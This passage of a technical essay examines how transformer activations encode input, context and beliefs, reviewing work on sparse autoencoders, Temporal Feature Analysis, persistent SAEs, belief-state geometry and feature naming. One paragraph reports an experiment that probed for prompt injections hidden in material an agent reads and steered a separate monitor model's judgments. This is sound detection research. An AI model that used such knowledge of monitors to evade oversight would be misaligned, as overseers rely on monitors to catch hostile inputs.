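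Fodor and McLaughlin also object, in a passage Guarini quotes, that even if a network can be wired to have the right parts, connectionism allows other wirings just as easily. In one of these, a network can represent that Jack loves Jill only if it can represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. Guarini answers that this is true of networks in general but not of those that build every representation by Smolensky's rule. Transformers don't follow that rule, so the objection still applies to them. Their design allows an activation to have a separable input part but doesn't guarantee it.

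### The sum inside a transformer

A transformer builds its residual stream by addition, so the stream at the word "bank" is exactly the embedding of "bank" plus a remainder. This does not guarantee that the embedding is the input part and the remainder is the context part.

The remainder also depends on "bank", though. An MLP receives the stream after attention has already mixed it, and its output isn't generally a sum of separate effects. Attention depends on the current token too, because each head decides how much weight to give an earlier position by comparing it with the current one. Imagine a head that copies the first of two earlier inputs if the current input is 1, and the second if the current input is 0, and then adds the copy to the current input. Here are the results for two contexts:

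| Earlier inputs | State if the current input is 1 | State if the current input is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Opposite corners add up to 3 and 1, so the state has no additive split, even though everything the head fetched came from earlier positions. A record of where each piece of an activation came from, such as the one Kobayashi and colleagues computed for BERT, can therefore be exact without showing what each piece depends on. Later layers may also remove information about the token, and the remainder would then include a negative copy of part of the embedding.

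### Why sparse autoencoders treat tokens as independent

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a popular way to divide activations into parts, don't try to separate the input from the context. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) argues that SAEs still make a strong assumption about context, which is that features at different tokens are unrelated.

Call the activation at token t v(t), the strengths of its features z(t), and the dictionary D. Training looks for the dictionary and strengths that make this total small:

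sum over t of [ |v(t) − D · z(t)|² + β · R(z(t)) ]

The squared term is the reconstruction error. R is a penalty that grows as the SAE uses more features, or stronger ones, and β sets how much the penalty matters. Lubana and colleagues interpret the total as a negative log probability, so that minimizing it means finding the most probable features given the activations. On this interpretation, the penalty expresses a prior, which is how probable each set of features would be before anyone looked at the activations. The penalty is a sum over tokens. Since adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, the prior is a product:

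P(z(1), …, z(T)) ∝ p(z(1)) · p(z(2)) · … · p(z(T))

A product of identical terms is the joint probability of variables that are independent and share one distribution. If the penalty counts active features, a Harry Potter feature that is active at ten tokens in a row adds 10 to the penalty, and so do ten unrelated features that are active once each. The penalty is therefore no lower when one topic continues than when the topic keeps changing.

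This doesn't stop a feature from persisting. If the direction for Harry Potter is present in ten activations, an SAE can reduce its error by using it in all ten. The assumption does more harm when the SAE can use too few features per token. A shared distribution implies that every token needs about the same number of features, but Lubana and colleagues found that activations become more complicated as a text goes on. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations at each position, which is roughly the number of independent ways the activations vary from text to text. It rose steadily with position, but stayed almost flat in an artificial comparison signal whose statistics did not change over time.

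They also proved that an SAE with low error must assign different sets of features to some activations that are very close together if it may use no more features than there are directions in which activations vary locally. A gradual change of context could therefore look like a sudden change of features. BatchTopK, a common design, loosens the limit by applying it to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more features than others, but its penalty still doesn't connect a token with the one before.

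### How much of an activation the context explains

Lubana and colleagues also measured how well a weighted sum of earlier activations could reproduce the current one. With 500 tokens of context, the best-fitting sums explained up to 80 percent of the variance.

They plotted this figure beside a baseline, which is necessary because 500 vectors can explain a good deal by chance. An activation in Gemma-2-2B, one of the models they studied, has 2,304 numbers. If activations pointed in random directions, 500 of them would explain about 22 percent of another. Activations from an unrelated text would probably explain more, since all activations in a model tend to share some directions. Only the excess over what the unrelated text explains would be due to the particular context.

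The method also chooses the weights after seeing the current activation, so an activation can be "explained by the context" without being predictable from it. In the extreme case of the one-number network, suppose the previous state was 1. If the current state is 1.5, multiplying the previous state by 1.5 reproduces it perfectly. If the current state is 0.5, multiplying by 0.5 does the same. The context explains 100 percent of the current state in both cases, even if a coin flip decided the latest input.

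### A predictable part and a novel part

Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis as an alternative to SAEs. It divides each activation into a "predictable" part and a "novel" part. An attention module compares the current activation with earlier ones and builds the predictable part by blending features from earlier positions. An SAE then represents the remainder, the novel part, with a few features. The penalty for using features and the assumption of independence apply only to the novel part, and Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be false even there.

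They trained the method on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. It reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs did, and the two parts were almost at right angles. How large each part was depended on how they measured it:

| Text | Predictable share of the reconstruction's length | Novel share of the length | Variance explained by the predictable part | Variance explained by the novel part |
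|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 76.2% | 23.5% | 11% | 64% |
| Web pages | 80.5% | 19.5% | 17% | 66% |
| Code | 74.2% | 26.0% | 14% | 65% |

A part of an activation that is long but hardly changes contributes a lot to length and little to variance. Lubana and colleagues treat the predictable part's share of the length as agreeing with their earlier figure of 80 percent, but that figure was for variance, and the predictable part explained at most 17 percent of the variance. The two results don't support the claim that four-fifths of an activation comes from context. The choice of measure matters here as much as it did for the contributions of single tokens.

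The strongest evidence that the division is real comes from stories. Lubana and colleagues used GPT-5 to write 50 stories with clear boundaries between events. The predictable parts of two tokens were much more alike if the tokens belonged to the same event than if they didn't. The novel parts were generally dissimilar, as were the features from ordinary SAEs. In another set of simple stories, SAE features grouped tokens by word, putting occurrences of "and" together wherever they appeared, while the predictable parts grouped tokens by event.

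The researchers also separated slow from fast changes in the activations and compared both with each part on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow changes and 0.18 with the fast ones, while the novel part scored 0.19 with the slow changes and 0.75 with the fast ones. SAE features scored at most 0.37 with the slow changes and 0.54 with the fast ones, so they mixed the two but were more similar to the fast changes.

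The results on garden-path sentences are harder to interpret. In "The old man the boat", most readers take "the old man" as a phrase until they reach "the boat" and have to reread "man" as a verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions like "The sailors man the boat". They reasoned that the model has to allow for both readings until the object arrives, so "man" should be about as similar to the subject phrase in either version. This held for the predictable parts, but for SAE features and novel parts the similarity differed greatly between the two versions. Clustering the tokens by their predictable parts also grouped "man" with "the boat", while clustering by SAE features grouped it with "old".

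In a causal model, however, the activation at "man" is the same in "The old man the boat" as in "The old man slept". This activation can't show that the model has found the correct reading, because both readings are still possible at that point. Any link between "man" and "the boat" has to come from the activations at the later tokens "the" and "boat". A slowly changing part would also make neighbouring tokens look similar in both versions of a sentence, whatever the grammar, so I would put more weight on the stories.

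Lubana and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the parts. They assigned words such as "apple" and "car" to the points of a small graph and gave the model the list of words visited on a long random walk through it. The model began to predict words that were neighbours in the graph, although no text in its training could have contained those connections. The predictable parts reproduced the layout of the graph clearly, and the novel parts only partially. When they replaced one word's predictable part with another's, the model's predictions shifted to the new word's neighbours for four of the nine points. No other code they tried allowed this kind of edit.

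The division depends on the method as well as the activations. The two parts are trained together to account for the same signal, so one can take over the other's share. With Llama models, the novel part often did this late in training and left the predictable part useless, until the researchers changed how the novel part selected its features. In a deeper layer of Llama, the predictable part did not come to dominate as it had in the middle layers. Lubana and colleagues suspect that deep layers discard context that is no longer needed for the next prediction. That may be right, but the unstable runs show that a detail of the method can also change how the same activations are divided.

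### Whether "novel" means "current input"

Lubana and colleagues describe the novel part as the new information that the current token adds. This is different from the part that represents the token. For example, after "Once upon a", the word "time" adds almost no new information because the context predicts it, but "time" is still the current input.

Suppose the inputs to the a = 0.5 network always alternate between 1 and 0. After the first two inputs, 1 and 0, the state is 0.5, which will contribute 0.25 to the next state. The expected third input is 1, so the expected state is 1.25. The input part is the new state minus the old state's contribution of 0.25, whereas an ideal novel part would be the new state minus its expected value of 1.25.

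| Third input | State | Input part | Ideal novel part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as expected | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, unexpectedly | 0.25 | 0 | −1 |

The novel part measures the error in the prediction, so it is zero when the input is 1. If the inputs were fair coin flips, the expected input would always be 0.5, and the novel part would be 0.5 for a 1 and −0.5 for a 0. So an ideal novel part identifies the input by itself only where the context doesn't already determine it. In Elman's exclusive-or stream, it would identify the two random bits of each triple and be zero at the third.

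Temporal Feature Analysis departs from this ideal because its attention module uses the current activation to decide which earlier ones to blend. In a toy model that doesn't mix in context, the names Anna, Bob and Carla could have the activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If a text mentions Anna and Bob, and a coin flip then selects Anna as the next name, the module can copy her earlier activation exactly. The name then goes entirely into the "predictable" part, though nobody could have predicted it. If the text instead made Carla certain to come next without having named her, her activation would be entirely "novel". In this example, "novel" means "not a blend of earlier activations" rather than "unexpected" or "current".

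Real activations are less tidy, and the novel parts in the story experiments behaved rather like SAE features, which group tokens by word. The novel part therefore probably retains a lot of information about the current token. Still, a small novel part doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost the token, or a large one that the token was surprising.

### Features with different timescales

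Temporal Feature Analysis sorts information into two classes. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) instead let each feature have its own timescale. They first checked whether features in standard SAEs persist. They measured how far activations still pointed in a feature's direction after it became active, compared with the feature's overall average. If the average is 1, the value when the feature is active is 5, and the value ten tokens later is 3, half the increase remains. In Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the increase faded more slowly in real documents than in sequences of sentences taken from different documents, so features persist partly because a document stays on its subject.

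In a persistent SAE, an encoder computes a sparse activity e(t) for each feature from the current activation. The feature then updates a state of its own:

h(t) = λ · h(t−1) + (1 − λ) · e(t)

Each feature has its own λ, learned in training. It works like the one-number network, except for the factor (1 − λ), which keeps the state from growing too large. A feature with λ = 0.5 retains about 0.1 percent of an old activity after ten tokens, while one with λ = 0.99 retains about 90 percent. Most of the 16,384 features were fast, and a small group were slow. The method adds one number per feature, whereas Luo and colleagues estimate that the attention module in Temporal Feature Analysis adds about a billion parameters for a dictionary of the same size. In their comparison, persistent SAEs also reconstructed activations more accurately.

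The slow features carried information about the context. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects into one sequence and trained a probe to identify the current subject. The probe did almost as well with the slowest features as with features chosen using the subject labels. Slow features tended to become active at punctuation and conjunctions, and fast features at nouns.

Another experiment used prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. A probe was trained at the end of the suspicious passage and tested on detecting the injection up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and ordinary SAEs worked best immediately after the passage, but their accuracy then fell towards chance. Slow features retained more of the signal. Pushing activations along the slow features' directions had the largest effect on whether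 a separate monitor model, rereading the agent's text, judged that an injection had occurred. Because the experiment changed the monitor's activations and not the agent's, it doesn't show that such features influence an agent's own actions.

Since a persistent SAE stores its previous state, we can always split its current state exactly by subtracting λ · h(t−1) and dividing by 1 − λ, which gives e(t). The encoder computes e(t) from an activation that the language model has already mixed with context, so e(t) doesn't reflect the current input alone. A slow feature can therefore stay active because its own state fades slowly or because the model's activations keep triggering it. Luo and colleagues suspect that both contributed to the lasting signal in the injection experiment.

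A feature's speed doesn't show where its information came from. A feature for the riverbank sense of "bank" might be active at one token and then disappear, which would make it fast, even though computing it requires the earlier word "rowed". Each feature in a persistent SAE also carries forward only its own activity, so the method can't directly describe how one feature changes the effect of another. A combination of input and context, like Smolensky's brown liquid contacting porcelain, needs its own feature, or it ends up in the input features or the context features.

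## If a state does not represent the input, what might it represent?

Splitting an activation into parts explains it by the inputs that produced it, but one can also explain it by what those inputs imply about what comes next. A model trained to predict doesn't need to distinguish two histories that imply the same predictions, even if they end in different tokens.

### Beliefs about the source

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who knows the pattern but starts watching at a random moment has to work out where in the cycle the source is. It may be at A, where the next token is 0, at B, where it is 1, or at C, where it is a random bit. These are the source's hidden states, which are unrelated to the "hidden state" of a recurrent network.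 A source that moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each move is called a hidden Markov model.

The observer's belief state is a row η with one probability for each hidden state. When the input x arrives, the observer replaces η with

η' = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1)

Here T(x) is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. The final 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

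The observer starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first input is 0, the source was either at A, which always emits 0 and moves to B, or at C, which emits 0 half the time and moves to A. The numerator is (1/6, 1/3, 0), which sums to 1/2, so the new belief is (1/3, 2/3, 0). If a 1 follows, only B could have emitted it, and the observer becomes certain the source is now at C.

| History | Belief in A, B, C | Chance that the next input is 1 |
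|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

After either 0, 1 or 0, 0, 1, the observer knows that a random bit comes next. The history 1, 1 also ends in 1, but after it the observer knows that a 0 comes next. A state that held only the belief would therefore merge some histories and separate others regardless of the current input.

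A belief also contains more than a prediction of the next input. The next input is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after the sequence 0, 1 and after the sequence 1, 0. But the input following it is certain to be 0 in the first case, and has a 3/4 probability of being 1 in the second.

### Looking for beliefs in small transformers

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. For each history, they calculated an ideal observer's belief and used linear regression to predict it from the transformer's activation. This was in effect a linear probe whose target was a set of probabilities instead of a token.

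One of the sources Shai and colleagues used, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Any belief about its current state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. The researchers found a two-dimensional projection of the final layer's 64-dimensional residual stream that closely reproduced this fractal.

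A regression on 64 numbers might find a pattern that isn't there. To test for this, Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs so that the targets still formed the fractal but were paired with the wrong histories. The regression then put every activation near the centre of the triangle. With the correct pairing, a regression fitted to 20 percent of the data predicted the other 80 percent about as well as one fitted to all of it. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

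The fractal can't show whether the transformer's activations contain beliefs or only next-token predictions, because for Mess3 each can be calculated from the other by a linear formula, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. Shai and colleagues also used a source that produces Elman's exclusive-or stream, which is a better test because many of its beliefs give the same next-token prediction. After the first random bit of a triple, an observer has to remember that bit. After the second, only whether the two bits differed matters, so the histories 0, 1 and 1, 0 lead to the same belief despite ending in different inputs. There are 36 beliefs in total, including the uncertain ones an observer passes through before finding where the triples begin.

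Shai and colleagues reconstructed beliefs from the activations and measured the distance between each pair. They compared these distances with those between the ideal beliefs, and then with those between the next-token predictions. Distances between ideal beliefs explained 95% of the variation (R² = 0.95), while distances between predictions explained 31% (R² = 0.31). So the activations distinguished histories that led to the same next-token prediction but had different implications for the more distant future.

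However, this worked only when the regression received the activations from all layers at once, because no single layer contained the whole arrangement. Shai and colleagues explain that the last layer needs only the information that predicts the next token, so the model can drop other distinctions before then. The belief is harder to count as usable information because no single component of a transformer reads every layer together. Attention heads at later positions could each read part of it, though.

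It is not obvious why training a model to predict the next token would preserve information about later ones. A recurrent network that discarded the difference between the sequences 0, 1 and 1, 0 couldn't get it back, and its predictions would soon get worse. A transformer can still look back at earlier positions, so this argument is much weaker for transformers, as Shai and colleagues concede. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the exclusive-or task perfectly, even though no linear readout recovers the beliefs from it. Training therefore happens to produce linear beliefs, but optimal prediction doesn't require them.

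### What training adds

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found similar belief geometries in transformers and recurrent networks. Networks with random weights fitted the beliefs much worse, which suggests the geometry comes from training.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) casts doubt on how general this is. Its 15 trained transformers predicted almost as well as an ideal observer, and linear probes recovered the observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.925 in an easy setting, 0.849 in a medium one and 0.777 in a hard one. But probes on an untrained transformer did about as well. A baseline that received only the last four tokens matched or beat the trained activations on another measure of accuracy, with the largest advantage in the medium and hard settings.

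The source that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit shows how this can happen. Its last three inputs always determine the belief. For example, a random bit always follows 0, 0, 1, and a 1 always follows 1, 1, 0. If a network mixes recent inputs in enough random ways, a linear probe may be able to calculate the belief from its activations, even if the network itself never does. The two papers used different sources and measures, so their results can both be right. But a high R² for beliefs is weak evidence about what a network has learned unless an untrained network scores much lower.

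The rule for updating beliefs takes one input at a time, whereas a transformer layer processes all positions in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) identifies an algorithm that attention can use to update beliefs in parallel. According to the *Simplex progress report July 2025* (2025), from the research group behind much of this work, the theory correctly predicted the embeddings, attention patterns and activations of the small model that produced the fractal. This is better evidence than a probe alone, since the theory had to fit several parts of the network at once.

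### From artificial sources to language

Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that beliefs about everything that shapes a natural text would need more dimensions than a residual stream has. A possible solution is for the model to keep separate beliefs about separate parts of the text's source.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton et al., 2026) tested whether transformers represent separate beliefs about independent processes or one joint belief, using five processes of three dimensions each. Each token combined all five outputs into a single arbitrary number, so nothing in the data showed that there were five processes. A joint belief would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the activations, and the directions for different processes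 were nearly perpendicular. When noise made separate beliefs less accurate than a joint one, the models still learned the compact representation of separate beliefs first and later expanded it to more dimensions.

In these experiments, each separate belief corresponded exactly to a prediction about that process's next output. The experiments therefore show how a transformer divides up predictive information, but like the fractal, they can't distinguish beliefs from next-token predictions. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the result to two processes that influence each other. A linear probe recovered both beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992, again on artificial data.

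Balcells and colleagues gave six open language models, already trained on ordinary text, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The language models had to infer from the prompt both how the source worked and which state it was in. After enough letters, linear probes recovered the beliefs about the source's state with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of sources, the activations predicted these beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did.

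Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the models used these activations. They changed the activations at the last ten positions to match a different belief, and the output moved towards the predictions that belief implied. Substituting a random belief didn't have this effect. But every belief includes a next-token prediction, and changing that part alone might have been enough to move the output. They leave open whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions. The model they report on in most detail typically predicted only about as well as an ideal predictor limited to the last three to five letters, so it may depend on recent inputs more than the probe results suggest.

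*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used data closer to natural language. Jerpelea generated 400,000 short documents with Gemma-2-2B, pushing the model's activations at each token along one of eight unrelated feature directions. The choice of direction was the hidden state, which stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring of eight. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone and probed it for an ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state.

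The probe reached an R² of 0.49 and picked the correct direction 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for an observer who knew everything about how the text was made. A second transformer, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the result therefore came from recognising how each direction affects the wording. Jerpelea attributes the difference of about 0.08 to the first transformer having learned which direction tends to follow which. As expected, the two transformers did equally well on the part of each document before the direction first changed.

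Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each direction, and the eight averages formed a ring in the right order. Much of this came from context. Just after a change, the activation still carried traces of the previous direction, which was always a neighbour, so each average was closer to its neighbours' averages. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first change, the ring disappeared from the two main axes, though a weaker one remained along other axes. Averaging over many contexts removes their effect only if the contexts are unrelated to the input. In real text, the words before a word such as "bank" are usually related to it.

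Jerpelea accepts that this doesn't fully prove the case for language, since the experimenter imposed the hidden variable. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for similar shapes in pretrained models, without imposing a hidden variable, and treats it as an open question whether they exist for variables like the type of discourse or a word's role in a sentence. Such a search could be misled by several features that each cover a different range of one variable, because together they can form a triangle or a similar shape even if no activation represents uncertainty between the corners.

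### How histories can stay distinct and still share a belief

The injectivity theorem implies that different prompts almost always produce different activations. Whether an activation can still be a belief state depends on the definition. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) describes "causal states", which group together all histories with the same distribution over futures and keep no other distinctions. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses a looser definition, in which a belief state is any function of the history that predicts the future as well as the whole history does, so histories with the same distribution over futures can have different belief states.

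Under the looser definition, every injective activation, including those of an untrained transformer, is a belief state because it determines the whole history. The more interesting claim is that a simple readout of the activation gives the same result for all histories with the same future.

Suppose a network's state has four numbers. The first three are the observer's beliefs about the repeating source, and the fourth is the state of the one-number network with a = 0.9. After 0, 1, 0 the state is (1, 0, 0, 0.9), and after 0, 1, 1 it is (1, 0, 0, 1.9). The states differ, as injectivity requires, but a component that reads only the first three numbers responds identically to both. The regression for the fractal likewise kept only two dimensions of a 64-dimensional activation.

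It is also unclear what a belief is about. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data, so the data alone can't show that its source has a particular set of hidden states. Shai and colleagues choose the smallest model for this reason. Riechers and colleagues studied data that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate, but that a compact model borrowed from quantum theory can. The activations of ordinary transformers matched the quantum model, so it is safer to say that activations represent a probability distribution over future data than the probabilities of particular hidden states.

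### States that change how later words count

Part of a state may instead determine what the network does with later inputs. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) studied networks that classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Their main example was a gated recurrent unit, a network that can control how much of its old state it keeps. It stored the sentiment of the review so far as a position along a line, and words like "awesome" and "awful" moved the state in opposite directions along that line.

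Words like "not" and "extremely" moved the state off the line. The state returned over roughly five to ten words, and words read during that time had different effects than usual. To find such modifiers, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how sensitive the network's next state was to each input, and looked for words that changed this sensitivity. Two directions accounted for 96.2 percent of the variation in where the modifiers moved the state.

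A simple example is a state with two numbers, the sentiment so far (s) and a multiplier (k). Each word with sentiment v changes s to s + k · v. Normally k is 1, but "not" sets it to −1. Starting from s = 0, "good" (v = 1) gives 1 and "bad" (v = −1) gives −1, while "not good" gives −1 and "not bad" gives 1. If s were the sum of a part from the context and a part from the current word, the results for "good" and "not bad" would add up to the same total as those for "bad" and "not good", but the totals are 2 and −2. Immediately after "not", s is still 0, so someone who reads only s can't tell that k has changed.

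The real network is less tidy, but a formula of the same kind describes it well. If h* is a state on the line, the sensitivity J at another state h is approximately

J(h) = J(h*) + sum over p of [ ((h − h*) · m(p)) · A(p) ]

Each m(p) is a direction in which a modifier can move the state, and each A(p) is a fixed matrix that describes how movement in that direction changes the effect of later words. The further the state is from the line in one of these directions, the more the effect changes. With three such terms, the formula captured 98 percent of the variation in sensitivity.

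Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then removed the modifier-plane part of the state after every word. The network stopped handling modifiers but still added up positive and negative words. Removing a random plane had a negligible effect. The network therefore used the modifier-plane part of its state to handle modifiers.

The network's starting state is evidence that the state represents how to treat the next words rather than the word "not" or "extremely". Before the network reads any words, its state lies in the plane roughly where an intensifier would put it, and this makes the first words of a review count for more. Because no word put the state there, "give the next words more weight" describes that position better than "the last word was 'extremely'".

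This can also be true of beliefs. In Elman's stream, the first random bit of a triple determines whether a second bit of 1 is followed by a 1 or a 0. The belief that the first bit was 1 reverses the effect of the second bit on the prediction, much as "not" reverses the effect of "good". Beliefs that give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later tokens often differ in how they change the effect of the next input, so the predictive and control readings can describe the same part of a state.

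### Whether the input reading survives

A probe may not be able to distinguish these readings from the claim that the state represents the current input. Suppose a source repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, emitting them from positions A, B and C respectively, and a network's state contains only beliefs about the source's position. Once the position is certain, a belief in B means that the current input was 0, and a belief in C means that it was 1. A belief in A gives no information about the current input, because the random bit has just arrived. A probe for the current input would be right five times out of six, although the network keeps no separate record of that input.

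The input and belief readings compete only where they predict different things about the same part of a state. The histories 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 1 have different current inputs but the same future. A component that responds differently to them isn't tracking the belief alone, and one that responds identically isn't tracking the current input. The four-number state could contain one component of each kind, so each reading would be correct about a different part. On accounts that base content on what a component needs to succeed, neither part's content is the true content of the whole state.

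A single vector can fit both readings. In the experiment with five processes, the trained embeddings gave each of the 432 ordinary tokens a different vector. These vectors used only about 12 dimensions and were arranged by the information each token carried about each process. Each vector therefore identifies the current token, and its position reflects what that token implies about the source.

In natural language, the two readings also overlap because writers refer back to what they wrote. The random bit in the repeating source never matters again, so an ideal predictor can discard it. But the word "bank" is more likely to appear later in a text after "she rowed to the bank" than after "she rowed to the shore", so an ideal predictor of language would have to keep some record of the word as well as the scene.

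## Can a feature be named after its inputs, and does the name hold in new contexts?

A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of unnamed features. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most, then treat its activity in any new text as a sign that the model is processing the same thing. A feature's name can be accurate even if the feature depends on context, as long as its activity indicates the same thing across contexts.

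### From top examples to a name

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a typical procedure for describing a feature. Researchers run the model on a collection of texts and record how active the feature is at each token. They select the passages with the highest activity and cut each one to 32 tokens centred on the peak. They convert the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and mark the stretch where they are high. Another language model, the explainer, then reads the passages and writes a short description of what they have in common.

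One way to test a description of a neuron is to predict the neuron's activations from it. Bills and colleagues did this for GPT-2's neurons in 2023, using a method called simulation scoring. A language model reads the description and a passage, then predicts how active the neuron is at each token. The description scores well if the predictions match the recorded activations.

The short passages can hide the role of context. In a causal model, tokens after the peak can't affect the activity at the peak, and they make up about half of each 32-token passage. The passage also leaves out anything more than about 16 tokens before the peak, so if a feature is active because of a remark on the previous page, the explainer will name it after the nearby words.

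Top examples can also fit several names. Suppose we want to name the state of the one-number network with a = 0.9, using its highest values after three inputs. The top three histories are 1, 1, 1 (state 2.71), 0, 1, 1 (1.9) and 1, 0, 1 (1.81). They all fit both "the current input is 1" and "at least two 1s". The next history, 1, 1, 0 (1.71), fits only the second name. Some researchers add examples with lower activations, which would help here.

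The name also depends on which histories are in the collection. If each history contains at most one 1, the top example is 0, 0, 1, which suggests that the state represents the current input. If every history ends in 0, the top example is 1, 1, 0, which suggests that the state represents earlier inputs.

### One neuron, several names

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in a real model. They took 624,712 sentences from questions posted on Quora, Wikipedia passages prepared for a question-answering task, other Wikipedia text, and novels. To get one vector per sentence, they used BERT's last-layer activation at a special marker that stands for the whole sentence.

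In the Quora collection, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences in the question-answering passages began with dates and described events, such as talks about a new football stadium. In the novels, they included descriptions of characters taking a document out of a briefcase and a business card out of a pocket. Someone who looked at only one collection would have found a clear pattern and given the neuron a name that didn't fit the others.

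Bolukbasi and colleagues then had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random. Both people found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets that came from neurons, compared with 14 percent of the random sets. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Random directions in BERT's activation space did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82 percent of sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space and similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to have something in common. Those sentences may therefore share one pattern in one collection and a different pattern in another, without the direction representing either.

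Some directions did keep part of their meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for words that became steadily more or less frequent along a neuron's direction. They found such a trend in 27 percent of the neuron-word pairs they tested in the novels and 22.7 percent in the question-answering passages. For 5.9 percent of pairs, the trend ran in the same direction in both collections. Chance alone would produce about 3.1 percent, so there was some real agreement, but most trends in one collection didn't carry over to the other.

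These results concern neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features that each respond to only one thing, so names for these features could be more reliable.

### Naming a feature after its effects

A name can describe a feature's inputs correctly and still miss what the feature does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly in sentences about business and competition, and that makes the model more likely to produce words related to war. Together, these suggest that the feature is for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", but an explainer that reads only the activating texts might call it "business competition". On Millikan's account, a signal's content depends on how its consumers respond to it,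 so that name would leave out the more important fact, the feature's effect on the output.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of naming features by their effects. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for each token, and lists the tokens whose scores change most. This is quick, but it ignores the effect of the layers in between. The second runs the model on random prompts with the feature fixed at a high value, and lists the tokens whose scores change most. In both cases, an explainer turns the list into a description.

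Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the names by having the model write some texts with the feature turned up and others with one of two random features turned up. A judge model then picked the set of texts that best matched the name, where guessing would be right a third of the time. For features in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, the judge was right 49.2 percent of the time with names based on top examples, and 56.5 and 54.9 percent of the time with the two kinds of names based on effects. Names based on top examples were usually better for predicting which sentences would activate a feature. Combining the methods generally worked best on both tests, though Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that the test of effects is fairly noisy.

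They also compared the two kinds of names by hand for 100 features whose names had passed both tests. In 41 cases the names were similar. In 23, the effect-based name was a more general version of the other, and in another 23 the names described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. Disagreement may be more common among features in general, because this sample excluded any feature with a name that failed a test.

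Researchers call a feature "dead" when nothing in their collection of inputs seems to activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on the effects of 1,850 such features. The prompts activated 62 percent of the features in the residual stream and 9.1 percent of those in the MLPs. Most of the successful prompts were just a start marker and one token. Many features had therefore seemed dead only because the collection didn't contain the right inputs.

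### How reliable published names are

Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts feature descriptions, labels one feature "web development instructions". *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that texts written to fit this description didn't activate the feature at all, and that it responds to the programming language Dart. Neuronpedia describes another feature as responding to third-person singular verbs, but that feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. These two cases were chosen to demonstrate the paper's own naming method, so we can't infer from them how common such errors are.

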